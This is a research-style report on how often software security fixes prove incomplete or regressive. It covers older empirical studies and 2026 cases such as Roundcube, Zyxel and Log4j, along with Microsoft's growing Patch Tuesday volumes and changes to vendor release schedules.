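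The 9% figure that Li and Paxson describe as a share of bug fixes in three Java projects is actually the share of all recorded bugs, across all the Apache projects, that were reopened. The recorded bugs presumably include some that nobody ever fixed. Without duplicates, the figure falls to 6.3%. For the three projects that Gu and colleagues examined most closely, their numbers imply 3% to 5%. All of these figures probably understate how often fixes fail, because a bad fix doesn't always lead someone to reopen the bug.

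Gu and colleagues also defined bad fixes exactly. A good fix makes the program handle every input that triggered the bug correctly, without breaking its handling of any other input. An incomplete fix leaves the program mishandling some of the inputs that triggered the bug, and a regressive fix makes it mishandle inputs that it handled correctly before.

By this definition, the first XFS fix covered slightly less than half of *T*, because it missed every count that the kernel read as negative. The tun fix stopped the crash but added requests for automatic numbering to *N*.

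Developers can also fix a bug incompletely and then break existing features when they try again. Gu and colleagues describe a bug in Rhino, a program that runs JavaScript, which took three fixes in three months. The first fix left out one mode of operation, and the programmer wrote in a comment that they had "no idea" what to do about it. The second fix covered that mode but failed the project's regression tests, which check that existing features still work. The third fix solved the problem, and the final change was under 100 lines long.

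The highest figure comes from *An Empirical Study of Supplementary Bug Fixes* (Park et al., 2012), which examined follow-up fixes in Mozilla and two parts of Eclipse, a set of programming tools. Li and Paxson report that more than a quarter of the fixes in that study needed several patches. However, a second patch does not always mean the first one failed. In Li and Paxson's own data, 22% of CVEs had several commits, but only about half of those had a bad first fix.

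Fixing a regression, where a change breaks a feature that used to work, sometimes causes another regression. In *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2019) traced 1,579 regressions in Linux. Of the 1,542 commits that fixed them, 60 (3.9%) introduced another regression in the set. In one chain, involving the kernel's handling of graphics memory, a fix for some Intel chips failed on an older chip, and the fix for that chip caused a third bug. One of the main developers wrote of wanting to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix". The whole sequence took 290 days to resolve.

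Bugs in such chains took on average 2.4 times as long to fix as isolated regressions. About 86% of them were in device drivers and other parts of the kernel that depend closely on hardware. Xiao and colleagues point out that developers can hardly test a change on every machine it will affect. More time would help only if it gave developers access to more of those machines.

### Three ways to get a fix wrong

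Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, examined 26 failed security fixes in the Linux kernel. They had completed the work by August 2022. They use "incomplete" for regressive fixes too. Most of the failures were discovered within 50 to 200 days, consistent with Li and Paxson's median of half a year for incomplete fixes. Liu and colleagues identify three root causes.

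**Treating the symptom.** A crash shows developers where a program failed, but the mistake that caused it may be somewhere else. In a 2015 case, the kernel crashed because it used an invalid pointer. The first fix handled the pointer incorrectly. The second added a lock, which stops two operations from using the same data at the same time. In a 2017 case, a developer got rid of a crash by removing a check that deliberately halted the kernel when something was wrong. The kernel could then release the same memory twice, which was a new vulnerability. Developers usually have to undo such a fix and start again.

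**Some fixes miss similar code elsewhere.** The developer understands the flaw but doesn't repair it everywhere it occurs. A 2016 fix corrected several Linux file systems but missed tmpfs, which keeps files in memory. Another fix reached the main kernel, but nobody carried it over to one release of Ubuntu.

In some failed fixes, the developer understood the problem but **made a mistake in the new code**. In a fix for a 2005 flaw, a developer meant to clear two neighbouring fields but cleared the first one twice. The second field could still leak leftover data from kernel memory, and nobody corrected the mistake for 1,564 days. In another fix, the developer placed a check after a point where the program could leave the loop, so some inputs never reached it. A third fix did not release all the memory it reserved, which gave attackers a new way to make the machine unusable. The XFS and tun errors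 also belong in this group.

These are real causes, but 26 cases are too few to show how common each one is. Liu and colleagues found most of them by searching 17 databases and mailing lists for words such as "incomplete" and "incorrect", which could only turn up fixes that someone had publicly described that way. They report that failed fixes became rarer after 2010, but the evidence for this trend is weak because the numbers are tiny and some of the later failures may not be known yet.

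Missed code is the easiest of the three causes to search for automatically. Liu and colleagues ran a tool over the fixes for 1,615 Linux CVEs to find repairs that developers had repeated in many places, then looked for places the developers had missed. They found two cases. In one, developers had corrected a length check in several television drivers but left it wrong or missing in others. Maintainers had since repaired those drivers as an ordinary bug, without a CVE, so a count based on CVEs would not include this failure.

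The second case is harder to call a failed fix, because the original fix was complete when it was written. Developers corrected a flaw for a dozen types of processor in 2017. In 2018, other developers added support for a new type, NDS32, by copying existing code without the correction.

Automatic searches also miss many vulnerable copies of code. Qi and colleagues tested FIRE, a tool that looks for copies of known vulnerabilities, on flaws that had needed patches in several places. It found 52% of the vulnerable copies, compared with 90% in an earlier general test. The researchers suggest that the code often varies too much from place to place for the tool to recognise it.

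Fixes for ordinary bugs fail for a similar mix of reasons. According to Liu and colleagues, Park's team found that developers had forgotten to apply a fix to related code, mishandled some of a program's conditions or not finished reorganising the code. In 14% to 15% of cases, the second patch was in a substantially different place from the first and had little structural connection to it, so searching for code similar to the first fix would probably not have revealed where the second was needed.

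### Experience and knowledge of the code

Yin and colleagues found that 27% of the incorrect fixes came from developers who had never touched the relevant files before. This suggests that unfamiliarity with the code makes bad fixes more likely, but doesn't prove it, because such developers may have written the same share of the correct fixes. Yin's 2012 dissertation, *Characterizing system failures in commercial and open source systems*, which includes the same research, concludes only that poor knowledge of the code "may increase" the chance of an incorrect fix.

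Qi and colleagues found that almost all of the first patches that had introduced a new vulnerability came from highly experienced people, such as a project's founder or core developers. This is compatible with Yin's finding, since someone can know a project well and still be new to one of its files. It also doesn't show that experience makes people careless, because core developers probably write a large share of security fixes and so would account for many of the bad ones even if they were better at the job than anyone else.

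Difficult bugs may also go to the most experienced developers, so a simple comparison of failure rates could make experts look worse than beginners. In the Linux regression data, developers who maintain several parts of the kernel handled a share of bugs in chains about 2.3 times higher than their share of isolated bugs. Liu and colleagues cite another study, of security fixes in Mozilla, which linked incomplete fixes to the complexity of both the flaw and the fix.

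Several of these sources also blame time pressure. Gu and colleagues describe programmers, "hurried and overburdened as they usually are", who rerun only the input that caused the bug and move on when it no longer does. The blog post on Yin's study lists tight deadlines as the first reason, saying they leave developers little time to consider side effects and testers little time to check for them. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is backed by a comparison of hurried and unhurried fixes.

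### What each rate measures

Li and Paxson's 11% failure rate is the most useful baseline for security fixes in open-source software, though the true rate is probably higher. The studies below have such different denominators that ordering their rates by date would not reveal a trend.

| Study | Rate | What it measures | What it does not measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and Paxson | About 7% incomplete, 5% regressive, 11% either | Open-source CVEs whose first fix needed a repair more than a day later | Repairs within a day, repairs that mention neither the CVE nor the first fix, commercial software |
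| Qi and colleagues | 2.6% incomplete, 0.5% regressive | Open-source CVEs with a bad fix and its repair both listed in the NVD | Repairs that nobody added to the database, including most late ones |
| Afonso and colleagues | 10.4% | Testable npm patches that did not stop a known attack, including any wrongly recorded versions | Other routes to the same flaw, regressions |
| Yin and colleagues | At least 14.8–24.4% | Incorrect fixes for all kinds of bugs found after release in four operating systems | Security fixes on their own |
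| Gu and colleagues | 9%, or 6.3% without duplicates | Recorded Apache bugs that developers reopened because of a bad fix | The share of fixes that failed, bad fixes that led to no reopening |
| Park and colleagues | Over 25% | Fixes in three projects that needed more than one patch | Whether the first patch was faulty |
| Xiao and colleagues (2019) | 3.9% | Fixes for Linux regressions that caused another regression in the same set | Incomplete fixes, new bugs outside the set |

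## Have fixes become less reliable in 2026, and is haste the cause?

Reports of broken security fixes rose sharply in 2026, but the fixes may be no worse than in earlier years. More people now look for ways around fixes, and developers publish more of what those people find. These two changes could explain most of the rise. Haste probably contributed to some failures, but the available studies don't measure how much.

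### An eightfold rise in reports

The main evidence comes from Terra Security, which sells security testing and so has an interest in showing that patches need it. Its researcher Oren Yomtov began tracking broken fixes because the team kept running into them. *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* (Markovic, 2026) describes how the team checked whether this was typical. It searched every published CVE record and every advisory reviewed by GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code, for fixes that a later advisory described as incomplete or open to bypass. Such reports had been rare for years, but in 2026 the share of open-source fixes on GitHub that people later reported as broken rose about eightfold.

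The rates behind that figure are low. Antipov (2026) reports in *Linux чинят, а дыр становится больше* that about 0.2% of the fixes from 2019 to 2025 were reported as incomplete in a new advisory within 90 days, compared with 2.3% in 2026. As Antipov points out, that is about an elevenfold rise. Rounding doesn't explain the difference from Terra's "eightfold", since the smallest ratio consistent with these rates is nine (2.25 divided by 0.25), so Terra's figure must rest on a slightly different comparison.

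The number of cases is probably small too. GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* counts 4,101 reviewed advisories in 2025. At that volume, 0.2% would be about eight broken fixes a year and 2.3% would be about 94. A few active researchers could account for much of that increase.

The 90-day limit suggests that Terra counted forward from each fix and assigned each failure to the year of the fix, not the year the failure was reported. This matters because some failures found in 2026 involved much older fixes. In May, Pixee's *Weekly Security Briefings* (2026) reported that a Windows flaw Microsoft had patched in 2020 was open again, and that the original demonstration of the attack worked unchanged on a fully updated machine. If Terra had dated failures by report, a wave of such discoveries would have made 2026's fixes look bad, but the 90-day limit excludes them. Fixes released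 after early July had not had their full 90 days by early October, so the rate for 2026 may be slightly too low unless Terra left those fixes out.

Counting bad fixes by the date of the fix doesn't remove the effect of closer scrutiny, however. People had the same 90 days to find flaws in a fix from 2023 as in one from 2026, but they had much better tools in 2026. They could therefore find far more flaws in the 2026 fixes even if those fixes were just as sound.

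Terra's method also depends on someone admitting in an advisory that the earlier fix failed, which is uncommon. Netlas' *When Patches Fail* (2025) cites research on 8,100 patches, 15.5% of which needed a later fix. Of the patches the researchers classed as unreliable, 84.6% had never been disclosed as incomplete.

Li and Paxson's older data suggest that the 0.2% failure rate for 2019 to 2025 is more unusual than the 2.3% rate for 2026. In their data, 7.4% of fixes were incomplete, and the median time to the follow-up was 181.5 days. If failures were discovered at a steady rate, about 29% of them would be found within 90 days (1 − 2^(−90/181.5) ≈ 0.29). That is about 2% of all fixes, close to Terra's rate for 2026. The match is partly luck, since the two studies cover different projects. Still, fixes from 2019 to 2025 probably failed far more often than 0.2% of the time, and most of the failures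 never got an advisory that said so.

Terra also found that fixes for vulnerabilities in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog were later reported broken about four times as often as other fixes from the same vendors. Because the comparison is within each vendor, attackers' preference for careless companies can't alone explain the difference. Yomtov thinks the likely reason is that more people study the patches for exploited flaws. But haste, or flaws that are harder to fix, could produce the same difference.

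For the Linux kernel, Terra instead measured the share of recorded vulnerabilities that arose in code developers had added to fix another vulnerability. The share was 3.2% as of 8 October, Antipov reports. It was about 10% in two frequently changed parts of the kernel, one for sharing files over a network and one for scheduling network traffic. These are shares of vulnerabilities, so they don't mean that one fix in ten fails there. In one chain of errors, a 2023 change introduced a mistake in how the kernel tracks open files that programs pass to each other. The fix for that mistake could make the kernel hang, and the next fix was incomplete. The shares cover all years combined, so they can't show whether 2026 was worse than earlier years.

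### Broken fixes in 2026

Roundcube, a webmail program, had a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw, which lets an attacker make a server send requests to addresses that outsiders can't normally reach. In March 2026 its developers fixed the flaw by blocking links to private addresses. Their check missed other ways of writing those addresses and domain names that point to them. Closing the gaps took further fixes, covered by three more CVEs and released in May, July and August.

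Over five months, Roundcube's developers repeatedly left something off their list of forbidden inputs. A hurried developer may choose such a list because it is quick to write, but a developer with plenty of time can also leave something off. A sounder fix would check each request's actual destination, however the address is written.

Microsoft's February 2026 patch for CVE-2026-21510 was more urgent because APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, was already exploiting the flaw. It was in the Windows Shell, which displays the desktop and files. The internet company Akamai later found a way around the patch that could leak a user's NTLM hash, a scrambled form of a password that attackers can sometimes use to log in. Microsoft fixed the bypass in April as CVE-2026-32202, and CISA listed that flaw as exploited too.

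Markovic notes that Microsoft's new advisory does not mention the earlier CVE, so Terra's count, which relies on advisories that admit a failed fix, would miss this case. The count would include a failure in N-central, software that companies use to manage computers remotely. SANS, a security training organisation, lists CVE-2026-18577 as the result of "an incomplete patch for CVE-2026-18556". The flaw allowed attackers to take over accounts, and CISA added it to the KEV catalog in August.

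The failed patch for Zyxel's GS1900 network switches, devices that connect computers in an office, shows what an incomplete fix can mean for people who install it on time. The Hacker News' *Zyxel GS1900 Patch Fails to Block Zero-Day Exploit Allowing Root Command Execution* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 16 June | Zyxel announces a flaw, CVE-2026-7273, and firmware that fixes it |
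| About 17 August | Attackers take data from 996 switches |
| 21 September | GreyNoise reports the attacks, and CISA gives federal agencies three days to install the June fix |
| 29 September | The security company Binarly tells Zyxel that the exploit still works on switches with that fix |
| 23 October | Zyxel posts new firmware |
| Early November | Zyxel announces the new firmware in an advisory |

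The June firmware limited how many items a web request could contain but didn't check the size of each item. An agency that met CISA's deadline of 24 September therefore had to wait another 29 days for a patch that stopped the exploit. Neither GreyNoise nor Binarly says that the switches attacked in August were running the June fix, so the 996 victims may not have installed it. The dates also don't show that Zyxel rushed. The attacks became public three months after the first fix, and Binarly's report came 105 days after that fix, so the failure would have fallen outside a 90-day limit.

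WordPress, the software behind many websites, had a different problem in November. During some updates it unpacked a copy of the new version into a temporary folder, and an attacker who found the folder in time could run code on the server. The fix gives the folder a random name. But the update that installs the fix runs on the old code, so on many sites an attacker can still predict the name during that update (The Hacker News, *Installing the Fix for an Exploited WordPress Flaw Can Expose Some Sites*, 2026).

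Most sites could avoid this. Updates between neighbouring releases, such as 7.1.3 to 7.1.4, normally used a smaller package, which exposes a site only if the package contains the installer files. Owners making larger jumps could block web access to the folder first. The fix works once installed. Calling it a bad fix or blaming haste would be misleading, because a program that updates itself has to run its old code to install the new.

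Attackers were exploiting gaps in fixes well before 2026. *Déjà vu-lnerability* (2021), by Maddie Stone, then at Google, reported that 6 of the 24 zero-days detected in use by attackers in 2020 (25%) were closely related to flaws that were already public. *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023), also by Stone, put the 2022 figure at 17 of 41 (41%). With so few cases, the increase could be chance. These "variants" also include similar mistakes in code that the first fix was never meant to cover, so not all of them bypassed a fix. Still, at least a quarter of the zero-days detected in each of those years built on known flaws, before AI could read a patch and write an exploit from it.

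### Explaining the rise

Several things changed at once in 2026, and each could have raised Terra's figure. They differ in what else should have happened.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
| --- | --- |
| Haste | Quick fixes fail more often than slow fixes for similar flaws, and regressions rise along with incomplete fixes |
| More people and AI systems reading fixes | People find bypasses sooner, in old fixes as well as new ones |
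| Volume | Bad fixes rise in number, but their share rises only if reviewers are overloaded |
| Harder flaws | Failures are concentrated in certain kinds of flaw, and the rate for each kind stays the same |
| Changed reporting | More advisories admit a failure, but developers have to repair their fixes no more often than before |

**Closer reading** of patches is the best-supported explanation. Antipov cites specialists who used AI in September to analyse a patch from MikroTik, a network equipment maker, in an hour. In August, researchers bypassed PaperCut's first emergency patch the day it was released. Pixee's *The Week the Defenders Bet on Time* (2026) mentions a flaw in n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, that a security company found while probing an earlier patch. Vendors can't avoid this scrutiny by keeping quiet about what they fixed, because anyone can compare the program before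 and after the update. SecurityWeek's *Silent Patches Don’t Stop Attackers* adds that the skill needed to develop sophisticated exploits has recently dropped.

People are also finding old failures, as this explanation predicts. These include the Windows flaw from 2020 and what the researcher Roi Nisimi calls backport gaps, where developers have fixed a flaw in a project's main code but not in a version that people use. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, says that searching for these gaps used to be very hard and is now very easy. Counting failures by the age of the fix would be a stronger test. If people in 2026 also found far more holes in fixes from 2022, a decline in the quality of new fixes could not fully explain the increase.

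Finding the same failures faster wouldn't alone produce an eightfold rise, though. If about 29% of them used to surface within 90 days, finding all of them in that time would multiply the count by only about 3.4. The rest of the increase has to come from failures that would once have stayed hidden, from more reporting or from worse fixes.

The timing of the jump doesn't show whether AI or haste caused it. Kobie (2026), in *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability ‘maps’*, places the jump in spring, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced models especially good at security work. Only approved partners could use those models at first, so most of the people finding bypasses in spring must have used something else or worked by hand. The announcements also gave developers a reason to hurry. Terra did not attribute the jump directly to AI.

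**Changed reporting** is likely to have had a large effect because so few failed fixes were reported before. If developers used to publish an advisory for only one in ten of the failures they repaired, publishing more of them could have multiplied Terra's figure several times even if fixes got no worse. Terra's eightfold rise is for open-source fixes on GitHub, where reporting was growing quickly. GitHub issued 2,903 CVE records in 2025, 35% more than the year before, and 679 organisations asked it for identifiers for the first time, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec. GitHub expected to issue over 50% more in 2026 if the trend continued. *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026) describes researchers using the site's private reporting channel at record scale.

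Projects that once corrected a bad fix with just a second commit may now also publish a second advisory. The total number of records grew by only 50%, far less than the eightfold jump, but the habit of admitting that an earlier fix failed could have spread faster than the total grew. Researchers could check this by searching the code itself for second fixes, as Li and Paxson did. If second fixes were as common in 2023 as in 2026, only the reporting would have changed. The EU's new duty to report exploited flaws within 24 hours can't explain the jump, because it began on 11 September, months after spring.

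GitHub also reviewed far fewer old vulnerabilities in 2025. As a result, it published the fewest reviewed advisories since 2021, even though new reports rose 19%. If Terra's totals for earlier years include many old flaws, they may not be quite comparable with 2026. But GitHub made this change in 2025, and Terra's rate stayed low until spring 2026.

The number of fixes has certainly increased. Microsoft fixed a record of more than 600 vulnerabilities in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). An increase in volume alone should not change the share of fixes that fail. That share would rise only if the people who write and check fixes had less time for each one, in which case volume would be a cause of haste.

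There are signs of such overload. In October, GitHub limited how many vulnerability reports people could send, and Google paused its payments for reports about its open-source products. In September, Pixee reported that people had reviewed only 8% of one AI system's 23,000 findings. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft tried to spare maintainers some of this work by turning thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six projects. If overload is making fixes worse, the projects with the largest increase in reports should also have the largest increase in failures. Terra's totals combine all projects, so we can't tell from them whether that happened.

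**Harder flaws** can explain which fixes fail, but they explain the jump less well. Terra found SSRF 4.6 times as often among broken fixes as among all CVEs. The ratio was 11 for prototype pollution, a JavaScript flaw that lets an attacker change properties shared by many objects in a program. Developers often fix both by blocking a list of bad inputs. Someone who reads patches for the training site PentesterLab (2026) has also noticed failed fixes clustering over the past year around SSRF and directory traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is meant to use.

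SSRF flaws became more common in 2025, but a change in the mix of flaws has a limited effect on how often fixes fail. If SSRF grew from 3% of all vulnerabilities to 6%, and fixes for each kind of flaw still failed as often as before, the overall failure rate would rise by about 11%. Even if every vulnerability in 2026 had been an SSRF flaw, the rate would have risen less than fivefold. Flaws could also have become harder to fix in ways that these categories don't capture, for example because AI now finds subtle errors that people used to miss.

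Haste could explain the higher rate, but so far nothing in Terra's data points to it specifically. If developers were testing less, they should also be breaking more working features, but Terra's GitHub figure excludes these regressions. Users do report broken updates, as they did after the Windows updates of January 2026, but an outage alone doesn't show how long anyone spent on the fix. Vendors are also under more pressure to ship. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reported that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, moved to a two-week update cycle in September because AI was finding so many Linux bugs, but that was too late to have caused a jump in spring.

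AI-written fixes are another possible cause. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) found that two leading models rarely produced a complete fix for six difficult vulnerabilities. Terra's totals don't separate AI-written fixes from human ones, so the share of failures that came from AI-written fixes is unknown.

### Does working faster make fixes worse?

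Researchers have studied speed in software development for years, mostly outside security emergencies. The best-known case is Firefox, whose developers often took a year or more to release a major version until 2011, when they began releasing one every six weeks.

Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2012), in *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, compared Firefox versions from before and after the switch to faster releases. Users did not encounter significantly more bugs after release, and developers fixed bugs faster, but the program crashed sooner after users started it. Souza, Chavez and Bittencourt (2014) studied failed fixes more directly in *Do Rapid Releases Affect Bug Reopening?* They found that developers reopened bugs about 7% more often in versions from the faster cycle, a small difference. They also warned that their three attempts to answer the question had given contradictory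 results, depending on how well they understood Mozilla's process at the time.

Faster releases changed how Mozilla tested Firefox. In *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues (2015) analysed 312,502 runs of Firefox's mostly manual tests from 2006 to 2012. Testers ran the whole set for slower releases, but for faster ones they concentrated on the riskiest features and regressions and examined those more deeply. This is some evidence that defenders respond to a faster schedule by cutting tests, and it shows that they can choose which tests to cut. But a security fix may break something nobody considered risky, as the tun fix did when it stopped OpenVPN.

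The Firefox results count against the idea that frequent releases must be bad ones, but they have little bearing on emergencies. On a six-week schedule, a developer whose fix isn't ready can wait for the next release, which may relieve the pressure to finish, while a developer facing attacks today doesn't have that option.

Experiments on time pressure test the effect of haste more directly, because the researchers decide who has to hurry. In *Time Pressure*, Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues (2014) had 54 people write test cases and review software requirements, with and without a tight time limit. People under pressure got more done per hour, with no statistically significant drop in the quality of their work. The researchers recommended moderate pressure only for short periods and for well-structured, straightforward tasks.

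Diagnosing a vulnerability often differs from the tasks in this study, so the result may not carry over. With only 54 people, the study could also have missed a modest harm from pressure. Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2020) reviewed the wider literature in *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* and found that pressure tends to raise short-term output at the expense of quality. This supports the general worry about haste, but neither they nor Qi and colleagues, who list incident-response pressure as a factor, quantify its effect on security fixes.

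The emergency over Log4j in December 2021 is the standard example of a fix that needed more fixes. Log4j is a component that Java programs use to keep records of what they do, and its flaw, known as Log4Shell, let attackers run code on a huge number of systems. According to the Apache project's list of Log4j vulnerabilities, the repairs went like this:

- Version 2.15.0, which users were rushing to install by 10 December, fixed the original flaw. The fix turned out to be "incomplete in certain non-default configurations".
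- Version 2.16.0 followed on 13 December and switched off by default the feature that attackers had been abusing. Apache first rated the remaining hole as minor, at 3.7 out of 10, then raised it to 9.0 when researchers showed that attackers could run code through it.
- A few days later, version 2.17.0 fixed a flaw that could crash programs.
- Version 2.17.1, at the end of the month, fixed a flaw that only an attacker who could already change Log4j's settings could use.

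CodeAnt AI, which sells code-review tools, describes these Log4j patches as each closing one bypass. That is accurate for 2.16.0, but the last flaw was a separate weakness that people found because they were all studying the same component. Haste could have caused the incomplete first fix, since Apache had received the report only on 24 November. But the whole industry was also checking the Log4j developers' work, so a gap that might have gone unnoticed for half a year in an obscure project was found in days.

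In the React emergency of December 2025, the team released a fix in four days, and it continued to stop the attack. Researchers then searched the surrounding code and found other flaws, including a denial-of-service flaw reported on 4 December. The first fix for that flaw took a week and missed a case. In January 2026 the team had to fix further denial-of-service flaws in the same code. Two fixes are far too few to show that speed is harmless, but they don't fit a simple rule that less time means a worse fix.

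The React flaw also led to a clearer failure of caution by a defender. On 5 December, Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, was adjusting its firewall to protect customers from the flaw. It sent one change to its whole network within seconds instead of in stages, and part of the network failed for about 25 minutes. The React code did not cause the outage. A staged rollout would probably have confined the damage to a small number of machines.

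PaperCut's first patch is the 2026 fix most likely to have failed because of haste. The company released it during ongoing attacks and had to replace it the same day. Hurrying may still have been the right choice, because a single, more careful patch might have come too late to stop the AI-run campaign.

The developers who fixed the PHP2Shell flaws had far more time than PaperCut. Researchers working with an OpenAI model found the flaws in early August, and a small group then prepared the repair in secret for about ten weeks (Pearlman, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). It changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code, far more than a typical security fix. The secret began to leak just before the release on 21 October, when CVE numbers appeared on forums and the researchers published a video of their exploit by mistake. AI sped up the discovery without forcing the developers to skimp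 on the repair, at least until the last few hours.

None of these studies or cases isolates the effect of haste on security fixes. Researchers would first have to establish that fixes have become less reliable before comparing hurried fixes with unhurried ones. They could run the same AI-assisted search for bypasses on fixes from 2019 and 2026, so that both sets get equal scrutiny. If the older fixes failed just as often, reliability would not have declined.

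## How fast do vendors ship fixes, and how often do their updates break things?

Microsoft still releases most of its fixes once a month, but its October and November 2026 releases each covered more than a thousand vulnerabilities, compared with 84 in March. Several Windows updates broke something that year, but the clearest examples date from January and April, before the very large releases began. There is no clear sign so far that releases with more fixes break more things.

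### Why updates come on a fixed day

Microsoft used to release Windows patches at irregular times, according to Wikipedia's article *Patch Tuesday*, so an administrator of thousands of computers could have to test an update and restart the machines at any time. In October 2003 Microsoft began releasing patches on the second Tuesday of each month, now known as Patch Tuesday, so that companies could plan staff, test machines and downtime in advance.

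The schedule also delays fixes. A fix that just misses one Patch Tuesday waits four or five weeks for the next, and if fixes become ready evenly through the month, the average wait is about 15 days. The delay does little harm if nobody else knows about the flaw, and the developers can use the time for testing. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, Microsoft can release an out-of-band update.

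Windows updates are cumulative, so each contains the earlier fixes for that version of Windows as well as the new ones. A computer that has missed several months needs only the latest update, and Microsoft has fewer combinations of fixes to test. The updates also contain more than security fixes. Microsoft's *July 14, 2026—KB5101649 (OS Build 28000.2525)* (2026) describes one that includes the non-security changes from the previous month's optional preview, any of which can break something.

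The drawback is that users can't leave out a single faulty fix. *Microsoft August/September 2026 Security Updates* (NICK_ADSL_UK, 2026) reproduces Microsoft's notes for August, which list 236 Windows vulnerabilities and one cumulative update per version of Windows. Office 2016 still got 18 individual updates. If one broke Excel, an administrator could skip it and install the other 17, but a Windows administrator had to install the whole update or none of it.

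### Microsoft's volumes in 2026

The table's main figures for June to September come from Microsoft's *June 2026 Security Updates* (2026) and from reposted copies of its later lists in *July 2026 Security Updates* (2026), NICK_ADSL_UK's post and *September 2026 Security Updates* (2026). The October and November totals come from Otto's *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* (2026). The March and May figures come from Petri's *Microsoft’s March 2026 Patch Tuesday Updates Fix 8 Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026) and *Microsoft May 2026 Patch Tuesday Updates* (2026).

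| Release in 2026 | Vulnerabilities | Other published counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March | 84 | |
| May | 138 | |
| June | 219 | 200, 206 |
| July | 622 | 569, 621 |
| August | 421 | 398 |
| September | 974 | 972 |
| October | 1,413 | 1,407, 1,415 |
| November | 1,094 | 1,093, 1,095, 1,235 |

People count the flaws fixed in these releases differently. Zero Day Initiative's *The July 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) counts 621 for July and says "how to count this mess is anyone's guess". Rapid7's *Patch Tuesday June 2026* (2026) counts 200 for June, but that leaves out browser flaws, and Microsoft had already patched 360 of those that month. Microsoft's July total of 622 also excludes 428 flaws in Chromium, the open-source code on which its Edge browser is built. Including them would have put July above 1,000.

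Some widely repeated numbers are wrong or misleading. *Microsoft's Patching* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a news report that gives 570 vulnerabilities for July and 620 for August. Both figures probably describe the July release, since *Microsoft’s July 2026 Patch Tuesday Addresses 569 CVEs* (scaveza, 2026) gives 569 and Microsoft's own July list has close to 620. The August release was much smaller, with 398 vulnerabilities according to *The August 2026 Security Update Review* (Zero Day Initiative, 2026). *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws* (Muncaster, 2026) calls November a record, but even 1,235 is fewer than October's total.

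The increase is large by any of these counts. Tenable's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday 2025 Year in Review* counts 1,130 vulnerabilities in all of 2025, fewer than Microsoft fixed in October 2026 alone. *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* (Greig, 2026) reports that the 2026 total had passed 5,160 by 10 November.

The work of installing patches has not grown at the same rate. Someone with one Windows computer installs one monthly update whether it fixes 20 flaws or 700. Some other flaws are in online services, which Microsoft repairs on its own servers. But each update now contains more changes, so more things could go wrong.

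Most of the extra fixes were not urgent when they came out. At release, attackers were known to be exploiting only one of November's 1,094 vulnerabilities. Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerability reports from researchers, noted in August that the number of flaws exploited as zero-days had not risen with the number of fixes. Its head of threat awareness, Dustin Childs, warned in November that this doesn't mean fewer attacks overall, because AI is better at working backwards from a patch than at finding flaws in closed-source software. Even so, Microsoft could have spent longer on many of these fixes before publishing them.

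Schneier expects the numbers to keep rising as AI gets better at finding flaws, then fall as it runs out of them. If he's right, the pressure on the people who write and test fixes will eventually ease, but he doesn't claim to know when.

### Which vendors changed their schedules

Microsoft explained the growth in its releases in *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* in May 2026. It said that its own staff had found a greater share of the month's flaws than before, many of them with AI, and that it expected releases to keep getting larger "for some time". When a vendor finds a flaw itself, no outside researcher is waiting to publish it, so the vendor has more control over the timing.

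Microsoft kept its monthly schedule for software that customers run themselves and continued to update its cloud services as fixes became ready. It also kept its criteria for which flaws need a fix. But it told customers to expect more out-of-band updates that "require immediate attention".

Microsoft's statement gives less information about testing. It describes more automation, more capacity for "validation" and continued human review, but it uses "validation" to mean checking whether a reported flaw is real and how severe it is, not whether the fix works or breaks anything. *Microsoft evolving Windows 11 vulnerability management*, a later Microsoft post, describes a similar process for Windows, in which several AI models debate each suspected flaw and a second system tries to prove it. This can save engineers time on false reports. Neither account shows whether Microsoft spends more or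 less time testing each fix than it did in 2025.

Other vendors have split their releases into smaller ones. By July, Adobe had moved from one release a month to two, on the second and fourth Tuesdays. This cuts the average wait for a finished fix from about 15 days to about 8, but customers have to install updates twice as often. Zero Day Initiative approves of the change and reports that Apple has said it will do something similar. *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Apple also released updates outside its usual cycle in November, fixing at least nine vulnerabilities.

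Canonical's move to a two-week cycle for Ubuntu in September fits the same pattern. Google went further before the AI surge, starting weekly security updates for Chrome in 2023 to shorten the patch gap.

Microsoft has also tried to make updates less disruptive with hotpatching, which applies fixes without restarting the computer. But it paused hotpatching for September and October, according to Petri's *Microsoft Temporarily Pauses Reboot-Free Hotpatch Updates* (2026). October's update would have needed a restart anyway, so the pause added only one restart, in September. Still, September's release was the largest up to then, and organisations that had stopped planning for restarts had to find time for one.

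A vendor with no patch ready can sometimes take the software offline instead of rushing out a fix. In November a researcher published more than 30 serious vulnerabilities in N-central, the remote management program that had already received an incomplete patch earlier in the year. Greig reports that its maker, N-able, shut down the copies it ran for customers and told other customers to turn off their own servers. This protected customers but left them without the service. Few hospitals or banks could shut down their main systems in the same way.

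### The January Windows updates

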